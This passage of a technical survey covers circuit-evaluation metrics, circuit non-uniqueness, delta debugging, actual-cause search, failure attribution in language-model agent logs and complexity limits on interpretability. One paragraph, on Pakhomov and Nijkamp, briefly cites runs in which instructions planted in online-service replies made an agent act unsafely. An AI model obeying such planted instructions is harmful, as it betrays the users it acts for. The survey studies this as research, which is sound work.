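where m is the logit difference. If the full model scores 4, the empty circuit 0 and the circuit 3, then f = 0.75. The score can exceed 1, because a circuit may leave out components that work against the correct answer.

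Faithfulness does not measure whether a circuit contains all the components that can produce the behaviour. In the OR gate, the circuit {x} has a faithfulness of 1 even though it omits y, which can also produce the output. To test for completeness, we remove the same components from the circuit and the full model and compare the results. The circuit is complete if the results stay close whichever of its components we remove.

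*An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* gives an example with a component A and two interchangeable components, B1 and B2. Performance is 1 if A and at least one B are present. The circuits {A, B1} and {A, B2} are both perfectly faithful. But removing B1 from {A, B1} lowers performance to 0.5, while removing it from the full model leaves performance at 1 because B2 is still present. Only the circuit with all three components is complete.

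A full completeness test requires checking every subset of the circuit, over a million for 20 components. In practice, researchers test random subsets, subsets with a known role, or subsets found by a greedy search for a large discrepancy. A circuit that passes may therefore still be incomplete, because an untested subset could show a large discrepancy.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues use a test called kill, which needs less compute. It patches only the circuit and measures how much performance the model loses. The score is 1 if the loss is as large as when every component is patched. In the OR gate, {x} has a kill score of 0 and {x, y} has a score of 1. A circuit can also score high because it contains general-purpose components, so they subtract the average damage to other tasks to get a score called net.

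### Results on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) compares circuit-finding methods on indirect object identification (IOI), arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, using models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. A circuit for a task makes little sense if the model cannot do the task, so some pairings of model and task are not useful. GPT-2 small answers 6% of the simpler multiple-choice questions correctly, while Llama-3.1 8B gets 92% right.

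Each method must supply circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model. MIB summarises the faithfulness curve using CPR, the area under the curve (higher is better), and CMD, the area between the curve and the line f = 1 (lower is better). If a method's circuits had a faithfulness of 0 below 10% of the edges and 1 above that, its CPR would be 0.9 and its CMD 0.1.

A circuit that outperforms the full model scores better on CPR but worse on CMD. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends CPR for finding the components that help the model succeed, and CMD for explaining everything the model does, including its mistakes. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that a method can score worse on CMD for correctly identifying components that lower performance, since including them lowers the circuit's faithfulness.

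Both area scores also give little weight to small circuits, although these are the ones people want. Circuits with 50% to 100% of the edges account for half of each score, and those with less than 1% account for one hundredth. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore measure size on a logarithmic scale.

Mueller and colleagues found that gradient-based scores and learned masks performed best. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining Edge Pruning with three versions of EAP gave the task's best results on both measures. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests RelP, which changes how the backward pass treats some of the model's operations. On Llama 3.1, RelP had the best CMD on three of five tasks and the second best on the other two. In October 2026, a single untuned run of JuntaLearner beat the published circuits of MAttr, a recent method,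 on CMD, kill and net.

These rankings do not show how close any method comes to the smallest faithful circuit, because nobody knows its size for these models. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that no established method yields unique or provably correct circuits for real-world transformers. Models with built-in circuits avoid this problem but are hard to produce. The same paper reports training transformers for 30 candidate tasks, of which only 8 passed its check that the model reproduced the intended computation.

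### Statistical guarantees and the inputs they cover

Circuit scores are averages over test prompts, so any guarantee is statistical. Bhaskar and colleagues tested their IOI circuits on 36,084 sentences. If these were independent draws, Hoeffding's inequality would put the measured rate at which the circuit and the model give the same answer within 0.9 percentage points of the true rate, with 99% confidence. The bound would apply only to new sentences from the same 30 templates, corrupted in the same way, and it would not hold if researchers had chosen the circuit using the test sentences.

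A good average can also hide large errors on individual prompts. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 2 on each of two prompts, and the circuit has 0 on one and 4 on the other. The averages match, so faithfulness is 1, although the circuit differs from the model by 2 on each prompt.

Hypothesis tests check whether a result could be due to chance. Researchers can compare a circuit with 99 random circuits of the same size. A circuit no better than a random one would have only a 1% chance of beating all 99. However, a circuit can beat random circuits and still be far from faithful. Shi and colleagues (2024) developed tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to it, and whether it is minimal. Circuits that people had built into a model met these criteria, while those found in trained transformers met them to varying degrees.

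The choice of prompts can change the circuit even within one simple task. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, divided addition into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each number, and scored Gemma-2-2B's more than 79,000 edges on each subtask. The subtasks fell into about five groups with similar edge rankings. Problems that put the longer number first were in a different group from those that put it second, and swapping the numbers sometimes changed the model's accuracy by over 20 percentage points. A circuit for "addition" can therefore be an average of several mechanisms.

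### Results on the largest models

Bhaskar and colleagues found circuits in CodeLlama-13B, a model with 13 billion weights and 3.9 million edges. The task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "(True and False) or True". They prompted the model with either an instruction or three solved examples.

| Prompt | Edges in circuit | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, circuit | Same answer as full model |
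|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 1,041 | 82% | 79.25% | 90% |
| Solved examples | 1,464 | 89.25% | 87.25% | 91.25% |

The circuits that Bhaskar and colleagues found contain less than 0.04% of the model's edges and are almost as accurate as the model. But they give a different answer from the model on about one prompt in ten, so their accuracy overstates how well they reproduce its behaviour. Finding each circuit took about 35 hours on 32 data-centre graphics processors, and the researchers could interpret only a small part of one.

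Researchers have run the 2026 methods above on somewhat smaller models. The largest model with circuits for whole tasks is Llama-3.1 8B, in which Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads on five tasks. Across their three models, JuntaLearner's circuits did better on kill and net than circuits from the gradient-based methods, and at least as well as circuits based on patching each head exactly.

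The largest model Yin and colleagues tested was Gemma-2-9B, where they only ranked features within a single layer. They trained a classifier to predict people's professions from biographies in which profession and gender were correlated. Removing the features that tracked gender raised accuracy on balanced data from 70.8% to 81.5%. This improvement shows that the ranking was useful, but not how much of the language model's behaviour the ranking explains.

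### Different circuits that pass the same tests

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one explanation passes the usual tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. It was small enough for them to run every circuit as a separate network, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly.

They then tried to explain each circuit as a combination of logic gates, with each neuron acting as one gate. On average, about 536 explanations fitted each circuit's activations exactly, for a total of 45,543. Most of these were incompatible with each other, meaning that they used different algorithms or placed the same algorithm in different neurons.

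Starting from the algorithm did not help. The researchers took two algorithms for computing XOR and looked for neurons that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm's intermediate steps would. Both algorithms matched the same network, in a total of 159 different ways.

As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit descriptions rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the search skipped the densest circuits. No network had exactly one description. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of descriptions, but the decline levelled off after four gates. In a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

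These counts include circuits with unnecessary parts, so some of the 85 probably contain others. Requiring minimal circuits would shorten the list, but Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the sparsest ones still left more than one explanation. They also question whether one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different algorithm.

Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on GPT-2 small with 12 random starting points per task. The circuits were about equally faithful, but two circuits typically shared only 50% to 70% of the edges that appeared in at least one of them. This variation may come partly from redundancy in the model and partly from imperfect optimisation.

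In response, Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states, or to give a causal reason for leaving any out. They also cite a proposal to accept an explanation only if it passes several kinds of test. In the OR gate, {x}, {y} and {x, y} are all faithful, but only {x, y} has a kill score of 1. Stricter tests can therefore remove some of the ambiguity, but they can also require a larger circuit.

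Another response is to accept several explanations if each is useful for prediction or control. Physicists similarly use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. An engineer who wants a small model of the OR gate's behaviour can use either {x} or {y}, but she needs to know about both if she wants to switch the behaviour off.

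## Finding the cause of a failure in programs and agent systems

Programmers were finding the causes of failures by deleting parts of an input and rerunning the program long before anyone searched networks for circuits. If a web page crashes a browser, they delete half the page and check whether the other half still crashes it. *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) automated this process under the name delta debugging. In 57 tests, the program cut an 896-line page that crashed the Mozilla browser to a single line. It also cut 95 recorded user actions to three: opening the print dialog, pressing the Print button and releasing it.

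Their algorithm, ddmin, starts with a failing input and n = 2, then repeats these steps:

1. Split the input into n pieces and test each piece alone. If one fails, keep only that piece and go back to n = 2.
2. If none fails, test the input without each piece in turn. If it still fails without some piece, delete that piece and lower n by one, but not below two.
3. If neither step shrinks the input, double n, up to one piece per part. Stop if every piece is already a single part.

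Suppose an input has eight parts, and the program fails exactly when parts 1, 7 and 8 are all present. The search then runs as follows:

| Current input | Pieces | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 2 | neither half fails |
| 1 to 8 | 4 | no piece fails alone, but the input still fails without 3 and 4 |
| 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 3 | still fails without 5 and 6 |
| 1, 2, 7, 8 | 2 | neither half fails |
| 1, 2, 7, 8 | 4 | still fails without 2 |
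| 1, 7, 8 | 3 | removing any part stops the failure |

Zeller and Hildebrandt count 19 tests for this example. Two of them repeat earlier tests, so 17 are enough, out of 256 possible subsets.

The algorithm stops only after it has tried removing each remaining part, so its result is locally minimal, meaning that no single part can be removed without losing the failure, but a pair might be. For example, if a program's source code crashes a compiler, deleting only an opening bracket may produce a syntax error instead of the crash, and so may deleting only the closing one. The algorithm then keeps both brackets, even if the compiler would still crash with both deleted. Ruling out every smaller failing subset of a result with k parts may take 2^k − 2 tests.

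In the worst case, ddmin needs n² + 3n tests for an input with n parts. This happens if no test fails until ddmin has split the input into single parts, and each round then removes only one part, always the last one tried. For 100,000 parts, that is about ten billion tests. In the best case, a single part causes the failure whatever else is present, and about 2·log2(n) tests are enough.

Real programs can come close to either extreme. Zeller and Hildebrandt fed long strings of random characters to Unix tools. For a plotting program, 24 tests reduced a million characters to one. For another tool, FLEX, 494 tests left 2,122 characters, and removing one more character took over 10,000 further tests.

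The smaller input may also fail for a different reason than the original. A 1,000-character input that crashed the text formatter NROFF shrank to two characters when any crash counted as a failure. When the program also had to crash at the same place in the code, 60 characters remained.

The output of ddmin is enough to produce the failure, but it need not be an actual cause of the original failure, because other parts of the original input might also have been enough. A variant called dd shrinks a failing input and grows a passing one until they differ by a single part. On the Mozilla page, dd used seven tests to find two inputs that differed only in the character "<". Removing that character from the failing input prevents the crash, so the character is an actual cause of the crash on that input.

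### Using solvers to find actual causes

Delta debugging doesn't require a model of the program, but it also doesn't search for witnesses, the variables held fixed to reveal a hidden cause. Ibrahim and Pretschner (2020), in *From Checking to Inference*, let a solver do this for the modified Halpern-Pearl definition. They write a logical formula with four requirements:

- the exogenous variables keep their actual values
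- the outcome does not occur
- every variable outside the candidate cause either follows its equation or keeps its actual value
- the variables in the candidate may take either value

Any solution describes a situation in which the outcome does not occur, and the variables that keep their actual values in that situation form the witness. A single query therefore replaces a search through all possible witnesses.

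An earlier version of the method checked minimality by listing every solution, which could exhaust the computer's memory. The newer version looks for a solution that changes as few candidate variables as possible. One encoding uses a MaxSAT solver, which satisfies all the required clauses and as many of the optional ones as it can. Each optional clause states that a candidate variable keeps its actual value. The other encoding is an integer linear program that minimises the number of changed variables.

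Suppose the candidate cause in the rock-throwing model is the pair of throws. The best solution stops Suzy's throw, leaves Billy's unchanged and holds "Billy's rock hits" at 0. The pair is therefore not minimal, and Suzy's throw is a cause by itself.

A third encoding finds a cause without being given a candidate cause to check. It sorts the variables into those it changes, those it holds fixed and those that follow their equations, and minimises the total number in the first two groups. Ibrahim and Pretschner define a cause's degree of responsibility as 1 divided by this total, so minimising the total maximises responsibility. If solutions tie, the solver chooses the one with fewer changes.

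These encodings can return a set that is not minimal. In the job-and-salary example, the salary copies the job, and either is enough for approval. Both variables have to be 0 to prevent the approval, so the checking encodings count two changes and report the pair as minimal. But the job alone is a cause, because setting it to 0 also sets the salary to 0. The third encoding handles this case correctly but can fail when the witness is large. Suppose Billy throws two rocks at once, with a separate variable for each hit. Showing that Suzy's throw is a cause involves three variables, one changed and two held fixed. Changing both children's throws involves only two, so the solver returns that pair, although it is not minimal. Testing the smaller subsets of each answer separately would catch both errors.

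Ibrahim and Pretschner tested the encodings on 37 models with up to 8,207 variables, including accident reports, security scenarios and artificial trees. On 224 queries about the larger models, both checking encodings answered every query within 100 seconds. The earlier method, with a limit of two hours per query, answered only 187. The third encoding, which is not given a candidate cause, answered 63 of 67 queries. Its performance depended on the form of the equations as well as the number of variables. It took 63 seconds on the largest model but 1,400 seconds on a security model with 6,600 variables, and it ran out of memory on one with 7,150.

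These methods require every variable to be binary and every equation to be known. A neural network's equations are known, but its activations take many values. For an AI agent, the equation for each step would contain an entire language model.

### Searching with interventions alone

The algorithms in *Searching for Actual Causes* only need a way to intervene and observe whether the outcome still occurs. A simulator can provide this, so the equations are not needed. The algorithms also work with random models and variables that have more than two values, and they look for all the causes instead of one.

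The basic algorithm is a beam search. It first tries changing each variable alone. If an intervention prevents the outcome, the algorithm records the changed variables as a cause. It ranks the rest by a heuristic that estimates how close each one is to preventing the outcome, and keeps the best b. It extends each of these by changing one more variable or holding one more at its actual value, and repeats. It skips any set that contains a cause it has already found.

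For the broken bottle, the heuristic can favour interventions that leave fewer variables equal to 1. No single change saves the bottle. With b = 3, the algorithm keeps the interventions that stop Suzy's throw, Suzy's hit or Billy's throw. In the next round, it finds that stopping Suzy's throw or her hit saves the bottle if Billy's hit stays at 0. It then discards the larger sets that also stop Billy's throw.

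Beam search with a small beam takes polynomial time but can miss causes. With an unlimited beam and no limit on the number of steps, the search is exact but can take exponential time.

A second algorithm uses the causal graph, which shows which variables feed directly into which others, to split the search into smaller problems. It starts with the variables that feed directly into the outcome and finds every way to prevent the outcome by changing some of them and holding the rest fixed. It then replaces changed variables with their own direct inputs and searches again. In the bottle example, it first changes Suzy's hit and holds Billy's hit fixed. It then replaces Suzy's hit with her throw, still holding Billy's hit fixed, and finds the second cause, her throw.

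If the algorithm solves each small problem exhaustively, it provably finds every actual cause. Discarding every set it finds that contains a smaller set it found leaves exactly the actual causes. A small problem with p two-valued variables has 2^p cases, regardless of the size of the rest of the model, but the number of small problems can grow exponentially with the size of the causes.

The main test used one of Ibrahim and Pretschner's scenarios, in which several attackers try to steal a master key. With 2, 5 and 10 attackers, the models have 25, 58 and 113 variables. The exact decomposition found all the causes in an average of 0.02, 0.15 and 1.23 seconds.

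The approximate versions were judged by their Dice score, which is twice the number of correct causes found, divided by the number of causes returned plus the number that exist, so a score of 1 means the list is exactly right. With five attackers and a beam of 8, the decomposition raised the score by about 0.9 over beam search alone.

The second test used 300 random models with five to ten variables each:

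| Method | Models with every cause right | Average Dice score | Median number of interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact decomposition | 100% | 1.00 | 938 |
| Exact beam search | 100% | 1.00 | 1,342 |
| Beam of 8, at most five steps | 63% | 0.70 | 200 |
| Decomposition, up to one input per variable missing from the graph | 40% | 0.61 | 256 |

Adding false arrows to the graph slowed the decomposition but did not make it less accurate, while missing arrows hid causes. An engineer who is unsure whether one variable affects another should therefore include the arrow. Beam search needed fewer interventions than the decomposition when every cause was a single variable.

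When a model behaves randomly, the same intervention may prevent the outcome on one run but not on the next. A third algorithm therefore uses more runs to test interventions whose effect is still unclear. When 200 runs were allowed per intervention and there was little noise, this cut the total number of runs by about two-thirds. When 50 were allowed, it barely reduced the total.

The user also has to decide how rarely an outcome must occur after an intervention for the intervention to count as preventing it. When each variable had a 10% chance of taking a wrong value, lowering this threshold from 30% to 15% reduced the share of fully solved models from about 70% to 38%. With so much noise, the outcome often occurred by chance even after an intervention that should have prevented it.

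The algorithms don't handle continuous variables, and there is no general method for finding a good heuristic. The researchers also know of no real system with both a causal model and a verified list of actual causes on which to test the algorithms.

### The decisive error in an agent's log

A language-model agent works in steps, such as writing a message, searching the web or running a program. If the task fails, developers want to know which step to fix. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) call a mistake a decisive error if correcting it would turn the failure into a success. If there are several, they choose the earliest.

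Their definition leaves the steps before the correction unchanged and adjusts the later ones "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this repairs later mistakes too, so the earliest mistake is decisive whenever the task is still achievable. A stricter test would correct only one step and let the agent continue by itself, and it could identify a different step as decisive.

Zhang and colleagues built the Who&When dataset from failures in 127 systems of cooperating agents that answered questions requiring web searches and other tools. An algorithm designed 126 of these systems, and people built the other, Magentic-One. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and decisive step in 184 failures. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, and they settled these by discussion.

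The researchers then tested three ways of using GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, to find the errors. They gave it the whole log at once, gave it one step at a time until it reported a mistake, or repeatedly asked it to choose which half of the log contained the error. The table shows its accuracy when it was not given the correct answer to the original question.

| Method | Agent, generated systems | Agent, hand-built system | Step, generated systems | Step, hand-built system |
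|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Whole log at once | 51.1% | 53.4% | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| One step at a time | 26.0% | 32.8% | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Repeated halving | 30.1% | 36.2% | 16.6% | 6.9% |

On the generated systems, every method was worse than random at finding the step. Averaged over both kinds of system, with and without the correct answer, the best methods named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time, compared with about 21% and 12% for random guessing. Naming the agent is easier because, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out, an agent may act many times, so a judge can choose the right agent but the wrong step.

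Accuracy fell as logs grew longer. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps. Reading the whole log used about 17,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per failure on the hand-built system. A combined method that first named the agent and then checked only that agent's steps used about 149,000 and found 12.3% of the decisive steps. These scores come from models from 2024 and early 2025, and the models available now are much stronger.

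Later methods train specialised judges. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes AgenTracer, an eight-billion-parameter model trained on 2,500 failures with labelled steps. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that such labels take a lot of work and are often ambiguous. Another method, OAT, needs no such labels because it learns what successful runs look like and flags departures. It can therefore flag unusual steps that are harmless and miss fatal mistakes that look ordinary.

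Even a much better judge has to guess what would have happened after a correction. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) show how logs can mislead in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. They studied runs in which planted instructions made an agent act unsafely. The instructions arrived in replies from online services in 84.9% of these runs, but 84.6% of the labelled tasks planted them there, so we can infer almost nothing from the first figure about whether this route is more dangerous than others.

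### Rerunning the agent

The alternative is to change a step and run the agent again. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step, reruns every later step that can be executed, and checks whether the task now succeeds. *DoVer* (2025) forms a hypothesis from the log, then tests it with an intervention. The intervention requires checkpoints, which are saved copies of the system from which a run can resume, and *DoVer* reports that adding them took considerable engineering effort.

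Rerunning also provides better labels for testing judges. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe Who&When Pro, a 12,326-label successor to Who&When. Its creators replay the start of a recorded run and then insert one error, so they know which step contains it.

Reruns can also separate an agent's new mistakes from damage left by its earlier ones. In ChainSWE, another benchmark that Pakhomov and Nijkamp discuss, coding agents fix a series of bugs in the same program. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each task began with a correct copy of the program, but 36.5% when they inherited their own earlier changes. According to ChainSWE's analysis, this inherited state caused 48% of the later failures.

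A rerun is informative only if it starts from the state that the original run had reached. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with 24 saved states of a simulated environment whose tools failed at random. They used a fixed sequence of actions and no language model. Copies restored from the same saved state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases at a 5% tool failure rate and in 20 at a 20% rate.

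The saved states did not include the position in the random number sequence, so every copy restarted from the same wrong position. Saving that position removed all the differences. Comparing copies with each other would have missed the problem because they all had the same error. Checking only whether the task succeeded would also have missed it, because the final results were identical in every case.

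Language models add randomness of their own. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) notes that hosted models can give different outputs even at the setting meant to remove randomness. A model that runs locally, processes one request at a time and uses a fixed random seed can reproduce a run exactly. Otherwise, developers have to compare success rates over many runs.

### The cost for a log with 50 steps

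Suppose a failed run has 50 steps and we know a correct replacement for each. Testing each correction on its own takes 50 reruns, and testing every pair takes 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225. There are 2^50, or about 1.1 × 10^15, possible sets of corrections.

If outputs are random, each test needs repetitions. By Hoeffding's inequality, 185 runs are enough to estimate one success rate to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. With checkpoints, each run only needs to repeat the steps after the earliest correction. At ten seconds per step, the totals are:

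| Corrections tested | Sets | Reruns with repetitions | Time, one run at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 50 | 9,250 | 26 days |
| Two steps | 1,225 | 226,625 | 2.4 years |
| Any set of steps | 1.1 × 10^15 | 2.1 × 10^17 | about 3 trillion years |

Running 100 copies in parallel would reduce the first time to about six hours and the second to about nine days. Fewer repetitions also help if a correction has a large effect, but with 20 runs the margin of error grows to 0.3.

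The table still leaves out witnesses, which are steps held at their recorded actions. After we correct step 10, the agent may behave differently at step 20, but the Halpern-Pearl definition lets us hold step 20 fixed. Each of the 50 steps can then be corrected, held or left to respond, which gives 3^50, or about 7 × 10^23, combinations. Some of these make no sense in practice, such as those in which the agent clicks a button on a page it no longer visits.

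### Two errors that are each enough

Testing one step at a time is practical, but it can miss the cause completely. Suppose an agent booking a flight enters the wrong date at step 10 and chooses the wrong airport at step 30. Either mistake is enough to ruin the booking, so, as with the two heads in the OR gate, correcting only one changes nothing, although correcting both would have saved the booking.

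Under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, the two mistakes together are the cause. Under a literal reading of Zhang and colleagues' definition, the decisive error is step 10, because correcting a step in their sense also repairs the steps that follow. The result of a single-step test would therefore differ from the label even if both were free of error.

Shah's method has the same model choose again at one step and continue from there, many times, so it doesn't need a correct replacement. If each mistake has a 30% chance of happening again, independently of the other, the booking fails in 1 − 0.7² = 51% of reruns from step 10, instead of always. Rerunning from any earlier step has the same effect, because this also repeats steps 10 and 30. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which choosing again still makes a statistically significant difference. Here that is step 10, and step 30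 gets no blame.

Shah also uses Shapley values to divide blame between steps. The method restores the recorded steps one at a time in random order, lets the agent choose again at every step not yet restored, and averages how much each restored step raises the chance of failure. In the booking example, keeping both mistakes raises that chance from 51% to 100%, and each mistake gets half of the 49-point increase.

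Shah tested the method on a small artificial model that fails only when two errors occur together. The true total was 0.91, and the method assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to the two errors. Single-step tests overcount in this case because preventing either error prevents the failure. The validation used only artificial models with known causes, so it does not show how accurate the method is for real agents.

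Computing exact Shapley values requires testing every subset of the steps, but sampling random orders of the steps gives an estimate. For 50 steps, sampling 100 orders and running each subset 20 times takes about 100,000 reruns, less than half as many as testing all pairs with the repetitions above.

Delta debugging can also find joint errors. If correcting all 50 steps makes the task succeed, its ddmin algorithm can search for a smaller set of corrections that still does. This takes at most 50² + 3 × 50 = 2,650 tests, or about 490,000 reruns if each test is repeated 185 times. In the flight example, ddmin would return both corrections, since neither is enough alone. The method requires a correct replacement for every step, and if random variation makes a test give the wrong result, the set it returns may not be locally minimal.

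### Dividing responsibility between agents

When several agents cooperate, developers may want to know how much each contributed to a failure. A common model of such a system is a multi-agent decision process, in which agents repeatedly choose actions while each sees only part of the situation. Treating every action as a variable in a causal model lets developers apply the degree of responsibility to an agent's actions.

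Calculating agents' exact degrees of responsibility, like searching for causes, requires checking a number of combinations that grows exponentially with the number of actions. Four agents that each act ten times produce 40 actions. Even with only two options per action, each action can be changed, held fixed or left to respond to other changes, which gives 3^40, or about 10^19, combinations. Stelios Triantafyllou and Goran Radanovic (2023) approximated the degrees of responsibility within a fixed limit on computation, using Monte Carlo tree search to sample promising combinations instead of trying them all. They tested the method on three team card games.

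Examining one decision at a time takes less computation. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes one such method, C3, which keeps the history before a decision fixed, samples other messages or actions for one agent, and compares the final results. With five alternatives for each of the 40 actions and 20 runs per alternative, this would take 4,000 reruns. But if two agents make separate mistakes that are each enough to cause failure, and both would repeat their mistakes in the reruns, changing one agent's decision doesn't prevent the failure, so the method assigns no responsibility to either agent.

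## What the hardness theorems imply for large networks

The heuristics and approximations described so far give usable answers without solving the hardest versions of the search. A pessimist can reply that these answers fall short of what people need from interpretability. The argument runs:

1. Useful interpretability needs minimal causal explanations.
2. Finding minimal causal explanations is intractable in the worst case.
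3. Trained networks are no easier to explain than the worst case.
4. So useful interpretability will not scale to large networks.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, come closest to making this argument. They were responding to cognitive scientists who hope that trained networks offer a shortcut to theories of the mind, because a researcher can observe and change every part of a network but not of a brain. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, had reported that finding the circuit behind a behaviour remains hard even with a complete wiring diagram and full access to every neuron.

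The second premise is their theorem. They come close to the third when they describe their results as lower bounds on how hard real interpretability questions are. They don't hold the first, since their paper on circuit discovery proposes quasi-minimal circuits, which are easy to find, for several uses. Their conclusion is also milder than the pessimist's, since they call their evidence preliminary and suggest looking for methods that exploit extra knowledge about a network's structure.

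### Which uses need a minimal explanation

Whether an explanation is good enough depends on its purpose. The table gives the worst-case difficulty of five tasks. The audit covers every possible input, and the other four concern particular inputs.

| Use | What is enough | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging: find a neuron that matters | a set of neurons with one known breaking point | polynomial |
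| Editing: change an answer with few patches | at most k neurons to patch | NP-complete |
| Disabling a behaviour and its backups | at most k neurons that include one from every faithful circuit | NP-hard |
| Audit: can we remove a given input? | a check of that one input | coNP-complete |
| Assurance: does the answer survive any k failures? | a proof that covers every set of k neurons | coNP-complete |

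The audit result comes from Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, and the others from Adolfi and colleagues.

Suppose the engineer is debugging the spam filter, which flags email x but passes a similar email y. Replacing every neuron's value in the run on x with its value on y gives y's answer, and replacing none gives x's. Binary search between these extremes finds a set of patches that makes the filter pass x, and one neuron in that set whose patch can't be removed without the filter flagging x again. The set may contain half the network, but the engineer now has one neuron to investigate.

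Small sets seem preferable for editing because each extra patch could disturb something else the model does, but size is only a rough guide to these side effects. Patching ten neurons used in many tasks can do more damage than patching fifty used in only one. An engineer can measure the damage directly by running the edited model on other tasks.

To disable a behaviour completely, she also has to disable the backups, such as the second head in the OR gate. The set of components she disables must be limited in size, because disabling the whole network would always work.

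Very few uses need the smallest explanation itself. One is the scientific claim that a network contains no simpler mechanism for a behaviour. Another is a safety margin, such as the claim that at least six neurons would have to fail before the answer changes, although this requires only a lower bound and not finding the six neurons. Adolfi and colleagues show that checking such a margin is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of neurons that might fail. With 20 suspect neurons and one input, a checker would test about a million sets, however large the rest of the network is.

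An audit is hard even though it doesn't require a minimal explanation. Simas studies when someone can remove an input from a system without changing any decision. One example is a classifier of handwritten digits that reads an image as 16 blocks, each with one of four values. On 510 held-out images, 11 blocks are enough to determine every prediction, but the classifier needs 15 to do so on all 4^16 (about 4.3 billion) possible inputs. For each of the four extra blocks, Simas gives two inputs that differ only in that block but get different predictions. Eleven blocks are therefore enough for a researcher who wants to describe what the classifier does on typical images, but not for an auditor who has to guarantee that the other five never affect a prediction.

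Simas could answer the question for all 4.3 billion inputs because the classifier is a decision tree. Each leaf covers a box of allowed values and gives one prediction. Removing a block is unsafe exactly when two leaves with different predictions have boxes that overlap on every remaining block, so comparing pairs of leaves is enough. A neural network doesn't come with a short list of such boxes.

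The first premise is therefore false for most uses. Rejecting it helps with debugging and editing, but much less with audits and assurance, which are hard because they must cover every input or every combination of failures.

### Which assumptions the theorems rest on

All the hardness results are conditional. Each shows that a fast algorithm for finding explanations would contradict some belief about computation. One of those beliefs was found to be false in October 2026.

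| Assumption | Status | What it implies for explanations |
|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | open | no polynomial-time algorithm solves the NP-hard problems |
| NP ≠ Σ2P | open | no efficient translation turns the Σ2P-complete problems into SAT |
| FPT ≠ W[1] | open | looking only for small explanations does not make the W[1]-hard searches tractable |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | refuted | specific exponential lower bounds on running time |

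FPT is the class of fixed-parameter tractable problems. Each of the last three assumptions implies P ≠ NP, so a proof that P = NP would refute every assumption in the table.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) concerns 3-SAT, the version of satisfiability in which each clause has at most three variables or negated variables. It states that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on some formulas with n variables. Beame (2024) explains in *ETH, SETH and Fine-Grained Complexity, Lifting* that this is a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP. P ≠ NP rules out only polynomial-time algorithms for 3-SAT, so it still allows algorithms that take far fewer than 2^(cn) steps.

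Internal models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently found subexponential algorithms for 3-SAT. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow gives the exponent in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly n · log log n / √(log n), where n is the number of variables. Divided by n, this exponent tends to zero, which refutes the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), but it does so very slowly. With base-2 logarithms and constant factors ignored, the exponent is still 0.97n for a million variables and falls to 0.13n only at 2^10,000 variables. The algorithm in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also counts the satisfying assignments. Both results have proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. According to Cook (2026), a simpler refutation appeared within a month, in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

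The algorithms do not speed up any real search. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm does an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, a number far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 2^266).

The NP-hardness results still hold, because 2^(0.97n), or even 2^(0.13n), is far from polynomial. Fortnow also points out that the result covers only satisfiability with short clauses, not every problem in NP. The best algorithms for the travelling salesman problem still take about 2^n steps for n cities, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Circuit search has the same difficulty. A formula for a network with 1,000 neurons and 100,000 connections has to represent the arithmetic as well as the choice of neurons. If each connection needs just one variable, an algorithm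 with an exponent of a tenth of the number of variables would take 2^10,000 steps, while trying every subset of the neurons takes 2^1,000.

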